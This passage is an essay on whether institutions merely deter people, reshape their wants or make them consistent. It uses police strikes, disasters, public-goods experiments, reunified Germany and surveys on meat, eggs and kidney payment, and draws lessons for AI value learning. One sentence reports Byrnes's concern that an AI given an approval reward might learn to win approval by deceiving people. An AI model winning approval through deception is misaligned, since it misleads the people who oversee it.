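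But the traders' values, like Anna's €10, are fixed from the start, and Gode and Sunder judge the market by how well it serves those values. Their result shows that a market can turn settled values into good trades without clever traders, but not that it can settle the values of someone like Ruth. The budget rule is also an odd sort of institution, because an auctioneer doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder and so can't stop anyone from overpaying. A bidder who refuses to overpay usually does so because of what she wants. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, reports that traders' intelligence makes little difference to some important market outcomes but affects others, so the structure of a market doesn't make up for every lack of skill.

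### What a penalty can do

A rule can also make one person's choices consistent. In Ainslie's model of discounting, the person choosing between 50 units and 100 units five days later switched to the smaller reward in the last four days before it was due. If a rule imposed a penalty of 40 units as soon as she took the smaller reward, she would be left with only 10, so she would prefer the larger reward throughout.

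| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 units, no penalty | Value after the penalty | Value of 100 units, five days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.91 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 16.7 |

She now prefers the larger reward at every date. Someone who saw only her choices could think she was patient, but she still discounts the future as she did before. If the penalty disappeared at the last moment, she would take the 50 units.

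The penalty works only if it is large enough and comes soon enough. On the last day it has to exceed 33.3, the difference between 50 and 16.7. A penalty of 30 would only delay her switch until six hours before the smaller reward arrives. A penalty of 40 would have to come within about five hours of her choice to change her mind. If it came a day later, it would count as only 20 when she chose, and she would take the smaller reward.

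This may be one reason why people who ignore a fine that arrives next month still respond to other people's disapproval, which they feel at once. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, participants' desires were about as strong when others were present as when they were alone, but they acted on fewer of the desires they resisted, as one would expect if other people's presence worked as an immediate penalty.

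### Constraining people, changing them or making them who they are

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, models institutions in general on the penalty. Property rights, for example, leave people as greedy as before but make theft a worse option than trade. Chai wants to build AI systems the same way. Their parts would compete for resources under rules that make aligned behaviour the best option for each part. If all institutions worked this way, the law that Ruth supports would get her to sleep without settling the conflict between her wants.

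Durkheim expected more from institutions, since he thought a limit would restrain people's desires only if they accepted it as just. Some evidence suggests that institutions do change what people want. The students in Isoni and colleagues' auctions moved their valuations towards market prices even when they faced no penalty for keeping the old ones.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested how other people could have this effect. He proposes that the human brain has an innate "approval reward", which makes it pleasant to think that someone whose opinion matters approves of us and unpleasant to think that they disapprove. A person with this reward comes to want, for its own sake, what her community admires. A perfectly rational schemer could gain the same advantages by conforming only when it was useful, but Byrnes points out that people often aren't that strategic, so they may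 do better if they simply want to fit in. He thinks the reward is very weak in sociopaths.

In the penalty example, losing approval would count as one of the drawbacks of an act. On Byrnes's account, approval also shapes what people want over years, because a child who has often enjoyed praise for being reliable can grow up wanting to be reliable even when nobody is watching. This resembles Freud's account of conscience, but with pride playing part of the role Freud gave to guilt. It would also explain why Ruth wishes she didn't want the videos, since she can imagine what people she admires would think of her. The proposal is still a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes has strong doubts about giving such a reward to a highly capable AI, partly because the AI might learn to win approval by deceiving people.

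The philosopher and economist Don Ross goes further, holding that dealings with other people help to make someone a single, consistent person. According to Vallier, he describes people as "politically complex societies of temporally located selves", which recalls Ainslie's bargaining selves. Ross adds that other people have reasons to hold these selves together. It is hard to share a flat or run a business with someone whose preferences change every hour, so family, friends and colleagues reward a person for being predictable, and she gradually becomes more so. *Economic reasoning and interaction in socially extended market institutions* similarly treats markets as part of people's economic reasoning, not only as an outside influence on it.

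Vallier sets Ross's view aside because Ross leaves conscious experience out of his explanations. That is a reason to doubt Ross's wider theory of the mind, but even if the theory is wrong, other people could still train someone to be consistent. Vallier's second objection is harder to answer. He says that nobody can use the idea of an extended mind to show that a person has stable preferences without already knowing what she wants. For example, office hours keep Ruth's bedtime steady and the video app disturbs it. Anyone who counts the office hours as part of her and the app as interference must already have decided that she really wants to sleep.

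These accounts differ on what would happen if Parliament passed the sleep law and repealed it ten years later. If the law had only deterred Ruth from watching her videos, she would return to them on the first night after the repeal. If it had changed her wants, she would keep going to bed early, at least for a while, and hardly miss the videos. If Ross is right and the law had become part of how the people around her kept her consistent, she might have no earlier set of wants to go back to. Cases in which real institutions changed or collapsed can help show which prediction is closest.

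### A version aimed at AI

Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, starts from a similar picture and concludes in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (Perry, 2023) that asking how to align AI with human values is the wrong question. She argues that no set of values people could put into words would hold in every environment, and that a person who believes she fully understands her values will be surprised by her own behaviour in a new enough one. In Perry's view, the values people state come from their experiences, their culture, their strategies for getting on with others and sometimes trauma. She allows that some deeper motivation may lie underneath, but doesn't think anyone could describe it completely.

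One reply is that people can state values that depend on the setting. Ruth might want silence in the office and noise at a party, and an AI could learn both. Leibo and colleagues' work on what is appropriate in each setting follows a similar idea. But this works only for settings that somebody has encountered or imagined, and Perry's point is about the rest. Someone in 1990 could not have said how she would want to behave with a phone that never ran out of videos.

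As an alternative, Perry imagines a chatbot that helps people notice patterns in their own thinking. A man called Jimmy comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks him to describe five or six other times when he felt the same, and what they had in common. In time he starts to see his belief that he isn't worth people's time as a habit of thought rather than a fact. Perry says the chatbot can do this without a theory of Jimmy's values. But if people construct some of their preferences when someone questions them, the chatbot's questions would also influence what Jimmy went on to want, making it another part of the environment that forms his values.

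### People who conform but still want otherwise

In 1961 the sociologist Dennis Wrong complained that his colleagues had adopted an "oversocialized" picture of human beings, in which people absorb their society's norms and want, above all, to be approved of. Drawing on Freud, he argued that someone who has internalised a norm feels guilty when she breaks it, but she may still break it, and she may resent it while she obeys. Bodily drives also continue to conflict with what society teaches. So if Ruth goes to bed at eleven because everyone she knows does, she may still want to stay up.

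Wrong's objection also applies to any theory that puts too much weight on approval, which competes with hunger, tiredness and sexual desire. But Durkheim recognized that impulses can persist under social discipline. He wrote that where only custom and force hold a discipline in place, "appetites superficially restrained are ready to revolt". A defender of the institutional view could also claim only that institutions make wants somewhat more coherent, not completely so. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it leaves open how much of a person's orderly conduct reflects what she wants, which observers can't tell from the conduct alone.

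### Who makes the institutions

It also seems odd to explain wants by institutions when people with wants make the institutions. *Economic interactions that are beyond simulation* quotes the economist Douglass North and his co-author Arthur Denzau, who described institutions as mechanisms that "individuals create to structure and order the environment". If people create institutions for a purpose, they must already have at least some wants.

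The people who make new institutions grew up under older ones. Vallier observes that hardly anyone makes choices outside institutions. Even a hermit was once a child among other people, and the few known children who grew up in near-total isolation had severe cognitive deficits. Researchers therefore can't find a person untouched by society and study what she wants.

The wants that lead people to make a rule may also be incoherent. Suppose most voters are like Ruth. If Parliament held a vote on a Sunday afternoon, most would choose to have phones lock at eleven all week, but if it held one each midnight, most would lift the lock for that night. The Sunday vote would make everyone's evenings more orderly, but only because someone had chosen to hold it on Sunday. An AI that later studied those evenings would find millions of people who seemed to prefer an early night.

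## What happens to wants when institutions change or fail

An AI that studied Ruth's evenings under the phone lock could learn more about her wants if the lock broke. The lock might have been deterring her, shaping what she wants or, as Don Ross's view implies, supporting her consistency. If it only deterred her, her bedtime should change at once and change back as soon as someone repaired the lock. If it shaped her wants, the effect should fade more slowly the longer she had lived with it. If it supported her consistency, her choices might begin to contradict each other even in matters unrelated to the lock, such as money.

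One institution could do all three things, so a single case is unlikely to rule out any of these readings.

### When the police stop work

The best-known case of enforcement stopping overnight began in Montreal on the morning of 7 October 1969, when the city's 3,800 police officers walked out over pay and 2,400 firefighters joined them. Time reported that the first bank robbery had happened by 11:20 and that shops began to close by noon. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* lists seven bank robberies, over 30 armed hold-ups and over 450 break-ins that day. A newspaper report from that week, kept in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, has ten bank robberies and 19 hold-ups. In the evening, taxi drivers angry about a limousine company's monopoly at the airport led a crowd to its garage and burned its vehicles. A provincial police corporal died in the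 shooting that followed, and the crowd then looted shops downtown. Quebec's legislature ordered the police back to work at midnight. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who grew up in Montreal, later wrote that the day ended his youthful belief in anarchism.

The speed of these events fits deterrence, but Montreal was an unusual city that year. It already had a wave of armed bank robberies, and separatists had been setting off bombs there since 1963. The taxi drivers had a particular enemy, and the firefighters were also away. Neither list of crimes includes a figure for an ordinary day to compare against. The crowd at the garage peaked at about 800 in a city of more than a million, so most people evidently didn't riot when they could have.

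There are better data from Brazil, where police in the state of Ceará struck for 12 days in February 2020. Their associations claimed that about 65 per cent of patrolling officers took part. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) used five years of weekly figures to forecast how many homicides there would have been without the strike.

| Week | Homicides | Forecast without a strike |
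|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 72 | – |
| First week of the strike | 201 | 68 |
| Second week | 137 | 65 |
| After the strike | 72 | 69 |

Killings in both strike weeks were far above the model's 99 per cent prediction range. The officers were striking over a long-standing pay claim, so a rise in killings probably didn't cause the strike. The pandemic probably doesn't explain the rise either, since Ceará confirmed its first case of COVID-19 two weeks after the strike ended. The return to 72 killings in one week is what deterrence predicts, although a comparison with another Brazilian state suggests that killings stayed somewhat high for a month. Aziani thinks revenge may be one reason.

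The pattern extends beyond Ceará. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) examined 29 strikes by Brazil's Military Police, the uniformed force that patrols the streets, and found 45 per cent more homicides on strike days. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 77 per cent. Strikes by the Civil Police, who investigate crimes, had no clear effect, and neither kind of strike increased traffic deaths.

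During a police strike in the Brazilian state of Ceará, suspected gang members accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase in deaths in the districts of Fortaleza, the state capital, that gangs were fighting over. An earlier strike, in 2011, had a smaller effect, when the two largest gangs in Brazil still had an agreement not to fight. The increase in deaths is therefore weak evidence that many Brazilians want to kill and that only the police stop them.

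Mancha attributes the killings to a problem of trust between gangs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 10 to each gang. Making a surprise attack on a peaceful rival is worth 14, fighting a rival who also attacks is worth 4, and the police impose a loss of 6 on any gang that attacks.

| | Police on duty | Police on strike |
|---|---|---|
| Both gangs keep the peace | 10 each | 10 each |
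| One attacks a peaceful rival | 8 for the attacker, 0 for the rival | 14 for the attacker, 0 for the rival |
| Both attack | −2 each | 4 each |

Whatever its rival does, a gang does better by keeping the peace when the police are on duty and by attacking when they are on strike. During the strike, both gangs therefore attack, and each gets 4 instead of 10. Each gang ranks peace above open war in both cases. An AI that inferred the gangs' wants from what they did during the strike would wrongly conclude that they prefer open war to peace.

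*Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) examined strikes in 11 US cities and found no significant or systematic change in reported burglary, robbery, larceny or car theft. But it could have missed a short rise in crime, because cities report these figures to the FBI monthly, and a doubling of burglaries during a three-day strike would raise the monthly total by only about 10 per cent. Striking police are also less able to record burglaries, whereas homicides come to light in other ways. Even so, the American findings are a reason not to treat Fortaleza as typical. Removing the police may reveal very little where few people are waiting for a chance to attack someone.

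### Why disasters usually don't bring disorder

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli argued for decades that looting doesn't usually follow hurricanes and earthquakes, although they also interrupt ordinary enforcement and most people expect it. According to Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, 70 to 90 per cent of people in a stricken area typically hear stories of looting, but researchers often can't find a single case. The cases they do find tend to involve outsiders taking things of little value. Most crime falls below its everyday level. After the 2011 tsunami, for example, recorded crime in the affected parts of Japan fell by about 18 per cent in a year, compared with about 7 per cent nationally.

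Disaster survivors help each other a great deal without anyone in charge. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, drew on more than 535 field studies by his research centre and on work by others. He reports that survivors begin searching for people before the danger has fully passed, and that such efforts typically account for over 90 per cent of rescues. Survivors turn to relatives and friends for food and shelter long before they turn to relief organisations.

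This is a problem for the support reading, because a flood takes away office hours, trains, shops and most of the other routines that are supposed to hold people together, yet survivors still set about finding their families. Quarantelli suggests that they weigh their options more consciously than they would on a normal day. But nobody has measured how consistent their choices are, and a person whose child is missing has one want so strong that others, such as Ruth's urge to keep using her phone, would hardly compete with it.

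Disasters are also a poor test of deterrence, because enforcement seldom disappears. Officials usually send extra police or soldiers to prevent the looting they expect. Neighbours who know each other can still disapprove, and the courts will reopen in a few weeks. In a police strike, by contrast, everyone who has been waiting for an opportunity to break the law learns that they have one, and people have no common task.

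One exception is the Caribbean island of St Croix, where looting was widespread after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Researchers have blamed the scale of the destruction, sharp inequality and a corrupt police force. News reports greatly exaggerated the lawlessness in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to *Metaphors Matter*, but a later comparison of burglary rates before and after the flood found more looting than Quarantelli's work would predict. Quarantelli limited his claim to highly urbanised, industrial societies. So cooperation usually outlasts a short failure of enforcement in places where people cooperated reasonably well before. This may be because their institutions had led them to want to help, as the shaping reading holds, or because people want to help their neighbours whatever institutions they grew up with.

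### Contributing with and without punishment

Experiments can remove enforcement while keeping everything else the same. In the game used by Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, four people each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a person who contributed g earned

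20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions)

Each player earns 32 if all four give everything, and 20 if nobody gives anything. But each token a player gives costs her 1 and returns only 0.4 to her, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. If she gives nothing while the other three give everything, she earns 44 and they earn 24 each.

In some rounds, players could see what the others had given and pay to punish them by reducing their earnings. This option greatly increased contributions, even though players who care only about money would never pay to punish and so should have given no more than before. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of participants gave nothing in the final round. With it, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of what people had, and in groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of participants gave everything in the final round.

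Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. People still paid to punish, although they could not benefit from any improvement in the offender's behaviour. In this version, each token spent on punishment cost the offender three. If three contributors each spend 2 tokens on the player who gave nothing, she loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 she would have earned by contributing. When the experimenters removed punishment halfway through a session, contributions dropped at once.

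If contributions drop suddenly, deterrence was probably what had kept some players contributing. Others may have wanted to contribute all along, provided the rest did too. Suppose three members of a group of four start by giving 20 each, then always give the average of what all four gave in the round before, while the fourth never gives anything. The three each give 20, then 15, then 11.25, and by the tenth round only 1.5. They have almost stopped contributing, although they still want to do as much as the others do. Someone who saw only the tenth round would think they were selfish and would contribute only under threat of a fine.

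In another version of the game, players could assign each other points that expressed disapproval but cost the recipient nothing. Contributions still rose, though by less than they did with fines, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that people find disapproval unpleasant in itself. The "institution" in these experiments is also made partly of wants, since it depends on some players being angry enough to pay for punishment. None of the games lasted long enough to show whether years of contributing under threat would make a person want to contribute without the threat.

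### East Germans after reunification

Researchers have studied people who lived under one set of institutions for decades and then, almost overnight, under another. East Germans grew up with a state that promised to provide for them, and in 1990 they came under West German law. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the old and others in need.

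East Germans favoured the state much more than West Germans did, and the gap was wider among older people, who had spent longer under communism. If the old regime had only made people say what it wanted to hear, the gap should have closed soon after 1990. It narrowed between the two surveys, but at a rate that would close it in about 20 to 40 years. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood, and the rest from individuals changing their views.

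East Germans were poorer and so had more to gain from state support, but Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that this explained little of the gap. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) later raised a more serious objection in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. They show that the two regions already differed in many social and economic respects before the Second World War, and that about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The people who left were not a random sample, so those who stayed may have been more favourable to the state to begin with, which would make the effect of communism look larger than it was.

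Differences that predate the war can explain the gap in 1997, but they less easily explain why it was smaller five years later. The narrowing is still fairly good evidence that institutions shape wants, and that they do so over decades rather than weeks. However, it concerns views about policy, and a person can change her mind about who should pay for pensions without changing what she wants for herself day to day.

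### A strong state and weaker rule-following

Institutions can shape people's wants without making them want what the institutions demand. In the early seventeenth century, a ruler named Shyaam founded the Kuba Kingdom in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. It had an unwritten constitution, courts with juries, a police force and taxes, which its neighbours lacked. Durkheim might have expected its subjects' descendants to have absorbed the habit of following rules.

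Lowes, Nunn, Robinson and Weigel (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, compared people in the city of Kananga whose ancestors came from inside the Kuba Kingdom with others whose ancestors came from just outside it, among peoples with similar origins and customs. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else by a rule that depended partly on rolling a die in private. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but a group that followed the rule would, on average, keep half. The descendants of the kingdom's subjects cheated more.

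Lowes and colleagues favour the explanation that parents put less effort into teaching children to obey rules when the state will make them obey anyway. For example, if a child brought up carelessly would commit ten thefts as an adult, a strict upbringing prevents all ten where nobody enforces the law, but only two where courts and police would stop the other eight. If a strict upbringing is as much trouble to the parents as five thefts would be, it is worth their while only outside the kingdom.

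The result counts against the idea that institutions only deter. All the participants lived in the same city and played the same game with no chance of being caught, but they behaved differently according to where their ancestors had lived. It also counts against the hope that stronger institutions teach people to want to follow rules, since the stronger institution here seems to have left that want weaker. But the evidence comes from a single kingdom, the Kuba, whose subjects may have passed on something else, such as resentment of taxes. Following the rules of a short dice game is also quite different from obeying the law.

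If Lowes and colleagues are right, a phone lock might affect Ruth in a similar way. After ten years with one, she could be worse at putting the phone down than before, because she would have had no reason to practise. If she had grown up with the lock, her parents would have had no reason to teach her either.

### Schooling and consistent choice

The closest evidence on whether people's choices fit together comes from adding an institution rather than removing one, since the evidence from Germany and the Kuba Kingdom doesn't cover this question. *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality* (Kim, Choi, Kim and Pop-Eleches, 2018) followed girls at secondary schools in Malawi, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive a year of help with school fees and a cash stipend. About four years later, the researchers gave the young women a series of choices about risk and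 waiting for money, and measured how closely each person's choices fitted a single ranking, much as Choi and colleagues had done with Dutch households.

The offer of support led to more schooling and more consistent choices. Because recipients were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to cleverer or richer families keeping their daughters in school. This is the most direct evidence that an institution can make a person more coherent in the economist's sense.

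The Malawi result supports only part of Ross's claim, since his view implies that a person should become less consistent once outside support stops. The financial help had ended years before the test, but its effect was still there. That looks more like a skill that people learn in school and keep, as Vallier would say. The young women may also have understood the task better, or been more comfortable with numbers, without having a firmer idea of what they wanted in life.

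More schooling does not always have this effect. Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, studied people in England born just before or just after the cutoff for having to stay at school until 16 instead of 15. The extra year raised their qualifications and incomes but did not change how well they made decisions about risk. A year at 15 in England in the 1970s may have added less than a year of secondary school does in Malawi, where many girls would otherwise leave.

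### Testing the readings directly

No study has yet taken a rule away from randomly chosen people and measured their conduct, wants and consistency together. Such a study wouldn't be very hard to run. An employer could offer to lock its staff's phones at eleven each night, and researchers could randomly assign volunteers to have the lock for a month, a year or not at all. The researchers would then remove the lock without warning and record when people went to bed, both on the first night without it and for months afterwards.

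Bedtimes alone would not show whether the lock had changed what Ruth wants, because she might keep going to bed at eleven out of habit while wishing she were watching videos. The researchers would also need to ask her, at intervals, how much she would pay for one unlocked evening. If her price was as high after a year of the lock as at the start, the lock was only holding her back. If the price fell during the year and stayed low after the lock came off, the lock had changed what she wants. A price that fell while the lock was on and rose again on the first unlocked night would be harder to interpret, since she might only have stopped thinking about videos she couldn't have.

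To test the support reading, everyone would also take the budget test from the Dutch and Malawian studies before, during and after the lock. If people choose less consistently after the lock ends, the cause might be lost sleep rather than the loss of the rule, so another group would need to get the same extra sleep another way, perhaps by starting work later. Because Ross's account is more about other people than about gadgets, the experiment would ideally lock the phones of whole teams in some offices and of scattered individuals in others. If he is right, people in the locked teams should gain more consistency from the lock than the scattered individuals do, and lose more when it ends.

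## Wanting an outcome and disliking the process that produces it

Ruth might vote for the phone lock and still hate the sight of the locked screen every night. Many people want a result while disliking what brings it about, and such wants can be coherent. The usual test of coherence comes from Immanuel Kant, who held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power, so far as reason governs what he does. Willing, for Kant, goes beyond wishing because it involves setting about getting the thing, much as intention does for Bratman. A person can will a means without liking it, as a patient does when she dreads an operation but signs the consent form.

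Suppose the lock is the only thing that would get people to bed. Ruth might dislike the dark screen but vote for the bill anyway. She might not know that the lock is necessary, because she has heard only that the bill protects sleep. She might want the lock on other people's phones, so that her colleagues stop yawning through meetings, but not on her own. Or she might intend to be asleep by eleven, believe that only the lock will make that happen, and still refuse it.

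Only the refusal breaks means-end coherence. If Ruth doesn't know about the lock, she can't be at fault for not intending it, though she will have to decide when she finds out. Wanting an exemption is also coherent, though Kant would have objected that she couldn't want everyone to claim the same one. Refusal is harder to prove than it looks, because an observer would have to show that Ruth intends to sleep and doesn't merely wish for it, and that she believes nothing else would work.

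### Government without the arguing

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans want good government but dislike the debate and compromise that democracies use to produce it, and would rather have unselfish officials govern out of public view. In a talk the same year, *The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy*, Theiss-Morse also disputed the idea that more participation leads to better decisions or better citizens. On this account, people take part in politics mainly to stop corrupt politicians from serving their own interests, and would happily withdraw if they could trust those in power.

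People give equally firm survey answers for and against this account. Levine compares an example of each in *who wants to deliberate?*. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that 86 per cent agreed that officials should "stop talking and just take action on important problems". In a later survey, 92 per cent agreed that officials should discuss and debate things thoroughly before major policy changes. If the same group had given both answers at those rates, at least 78 per cent would have agreed with both statements.

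That looks like wanting careful decisions but rejecting the process that produces them. Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, who wrote the second statement, offer a different explanation in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (2010). They think people answer the debate question based on how democracy should work in principle, and the "stop talking" question based on what they would settle for, given politicians they regard as corrupt. So someone who dislikes the debates she sees on television may still want better ones.

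They tested this by asking 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if they had more. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account predicts that people would be less interested if that influence fell. Only 8 per cent answered that way. Another 62 per cent said they would be more interested if it fell and less interested if it rose, and 30 per cent gave the same answer to both questions.

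Saying so takes no effort, so Neblo and colleagues also made a real offer. They invited people in 13 congressional districts to an online session about immigration with their own member of Congress. Taking part required an hour at a fixed time, background reading and four surveys. About 65 per cent agreed in principle, and 34 per cent of those who then received an invitation turned up. Other things being equal, people with stronger "stealth" attitudes were more likely to agree to take part, but no more likely to show up. The participants belonged to a standing survey panel, and people who stay on such panels may be more willing than most to join things. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general dislike of taking part.

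A later survey suggests that some of the impatience comes more from wanting leaders who favor one's own side than from disliking arguments. *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) reports on an online survey of 1,500 Americans in November 2018, nearly one in four of whom strongly preferred government without debate or compromise. Discomfort with political arguments predicted this preference only weakly. On a 0-to-1 scale of the preference, the most uncomfortable people scored 0.08 higher than the least uncomfortable. Support for leaders who would crack down on opponents and bend the rules for "people like you" predicted it much better, with a difference of 0.38 between the most and least supportive. Among people who opposed such leaders, discomfort with arguments did not predict this preference.

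Many of these respondents apparently want someone to settle the argument in their favour, leaving the unpleasant part to the other side. Their wants may threaten democracy, but they are coherent enough. The citizens Hibbing and Theiss-Morse originally described aren't incoherent either. They assume that most people want the same things, so they see no good reason for intense disagreement and don't believe debate is necessary. They could be badly wrong about that and still meet Kant's requirement.

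### Banning slaughterhouses and eating meat

Surveys about meat seem to show a plainer contradiction. The Sentience Institute, which studies how social movements can change the treatment of animals, found in a 2017 survey that 47 per cent of Americans would support a ban on slaughterhouses, according to Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming*. Only around 1 per cent identify as vegetarian, so many Americans appear to want to ban the slaughterhouses that supply their meat.

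Some of these people hadn't realised that the ban would take away their meat. The Food Demand Survey, a regular survey of American consumers, ran its own version in 2018 because its researchers doubted the figure. It also found 47 per cent support, but this fell to about 34 per cent once the researchers allowed for people who hadn't understood what they were agreeing to, more than a quarter of the supporters.

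Illinois Extension (2018) reports that the researchers considered even 34 per cent too high, because people had first answered questions about their discomfort with how the food industry uses animals. Questions about whether they ate meat regularly and thought it healthy might have produced a different result. The Sentience Institute acknowledged that early questions could influence later answers, and that it had not reversed the wording of many statements because it wanted to avoid confusing people.

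Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* surveyed 700 Americans and found even lower support for a ban, at 20.4 per cent in the control version of the survey and 7.9 per cent in an experimental version. The first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. But the earlier surveys show roughly 39 to 43 per cent support when one counts people with no opinion in the same way, so the drop is probably real.

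People who understood the question, still said yes, and had a burger that evening would break Kant's requirement if they intended to go on eating meat from slaughtered animals and also intended that nobody slaughter any. But agreeing with a statement in a survey falls far short of intending anything. A meat eater could also sincerely prefer a country where nobody eats meat, yet see little point in giving it up alone. Her purchases show what she prefers while the shops are full of meat, but the survey asked about a different choice.

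### Voting against the eggs in one's own fridge

In 2008, about 64 per cent of California's voters backed Proposition 2, which outlawed the small cages then standard for laying hens. At the time, 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, according to Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* NC State (2022) cites shop-scanner data in which cage-free eggs made up only 14 per cent of the state's egg consumption. Agricultural economists call this mismatch between votes and purchases the vote-buy gap.

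The voters and the shoppers might have been different people, since vegans vote but don't buy eggs. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, tested this by having the same people do both, with real food and real money. Each participant first chose between

- a cookie made with cage-free eggs,
- a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens,
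- a snack with no animal products, and
- nothing.

Participants then voted in groups of roughly five or fifty on whether to ban the cheaper, caged-egg cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left. In the control condition, about 80 per cent of those who had just picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it.

This pattern can be coherent. Suppose the cage-free cookie costs 50 cents more, and it is worth 20 cents to a participant for each cookie to be made with eggs from uncaged hens, whoever eats it. If she buys the cage-free cookie, she pays an extra 50 cents for something worth 20 cents to her, so she buys the cheap one. A ban in a group of five also costs her 50 cents, but if everyone would otherwise have bought the cheap cookie and now buys the cage-free one, it changes five cookies, which is worth $1 to her, so she votes for it. She accepts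 the higher price as a means of improving the treatment of hens, provided the improvement is large enough.

If this were the main cause, the gap should be wider in large groups. In a group of fifty, even someone who cared only 2 cents per cookie would vote yes. The gap should also be wider in large groups if people vote to express their principles, because one vote in fifty rarely decides anything and the voter risks little. Lusk tested both explanations and reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the gap was wider in the small groups.

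Ignorance was a somewhat better explanation, because some of the gap closed when the researchers made it very clear which cookies contained which eggs. But the share of people voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 points higher than the share of purchases that contained cage-free eggs. Lusk and his colleagues were left with the possibility that people have different preferences as citizens and as shoppers, which Lusk admits is not very satisfying. If they do, there is no single ranking of eggs that an AI could learn from both votes and purchases.

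After the ban, between 22 and 43 per cent of participants who had previously bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. A participant who votes for the ban and then buys nothing has coherent wants, since she has given up the cookie. But the farmer who has paid for new barns is worse off. Lusk credits his co-author Glynn Tonsor with calling Proposition 2 an unfunded mandate, in which voters made producers adopt costlier methods that shoppers had already shown they wouldn't pay for. So some voters probably wanted others to bear the cost, and some didn't realise there would be one. A voter would break means-end coherence only if she intended to end the cages, knew that this required more expensive eggs, and refused to let anyone charge more for them.

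### Paying people for their kidneys

The clearest evidence comes from a study that varied the size of the benefit while keeping the disliked process the same. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 US residents whether they would support paying kidney donors, which is illegal almost everywhere. About 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney at the time. Each participant considered one scheme, which paid donors $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tax credits. The money came from either a public agency or the patient. Participants said whether they preferred the scheme to the current system under five possible outcomes, ranging from no extra transplants, which would leave about half of the yearly demand unmet, to enough for everyone.

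The amount and form of payment made little difference to support. The source of the money made a large one.

| Who pays the donor | Support if payment adds no transplants | Support if it meets all the demand |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency | 64% | 77% |
| The patient | 49% | 63% |

A scheme in which patients pay and everyone gets a kidney was about as popular as one in which the state pays and no additional patients get one. Participants objected to payment by patients mainly because they thought it would be unfair to other patients.

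About 46 per cent of respondents favoured payment however many additional transplants it produced, 21 per cent always opposed it, and 18 per cent opposed it at first but switched once the gain was large enough. Another 4.5 per cent supported payment until it produced too many transplants, perhaps because more transplants meant more of a trade they disliked. According to Ercolano (2019), Macis describes the 18 per cent as people who dislike payment but will accept it if it saves many lives. The survey also shows how many additional transplants they required before accepting it.

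Elias and colleagues describe the choice with a simple formula,

U = Π + ρQ

where Q is the gain in transplants, ρ is how much the person values each unit of gain, and Π is how she feels about the process itself compared with the current one. She supports the scheme if U is above zero. Let Q be the extra share of demand that the scheme meets, so that it runs from 0 to 50 percentage points, and suppose that ρ is 0.2. If Π is −6, she switches when Q passes 30. If Π is −15, she would need a gain of more than 75 points, which is impossible, so she opposes payment throughout. She still values every transplant as much as the person who switched. An AI that saw only her five refusals might conclude that she didn't care whether patients got kidneys.

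Most of the people who always opposed payment gave up a dollar rather than support it. Elias and colleagues offered participants an extra $1 if they authorised a $1 donation to a foundation that favours wider compensation for donors. The offer was accepted by 21.4 per cent of those who had opposed payment at every level, compared with 42.9 per cent of the others.

These firm opponents can be coherent even though they want patients to live and reject a system that, by assumption, would save them. Kant's requirement applies only if they intend to end the shortage and believe that payment is the only way to do it. In the survey, they compared payment only with the current system, and someone could reasonably hope for more donations after death or more swaps between pairs of donors and patients. Others may believe that some means are wrong whatever they achieve, and so refuse to end the shortage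 through payment. If there is no other way, they can still wish for the shortage to end without intending to end it.

### When the process matters in itself

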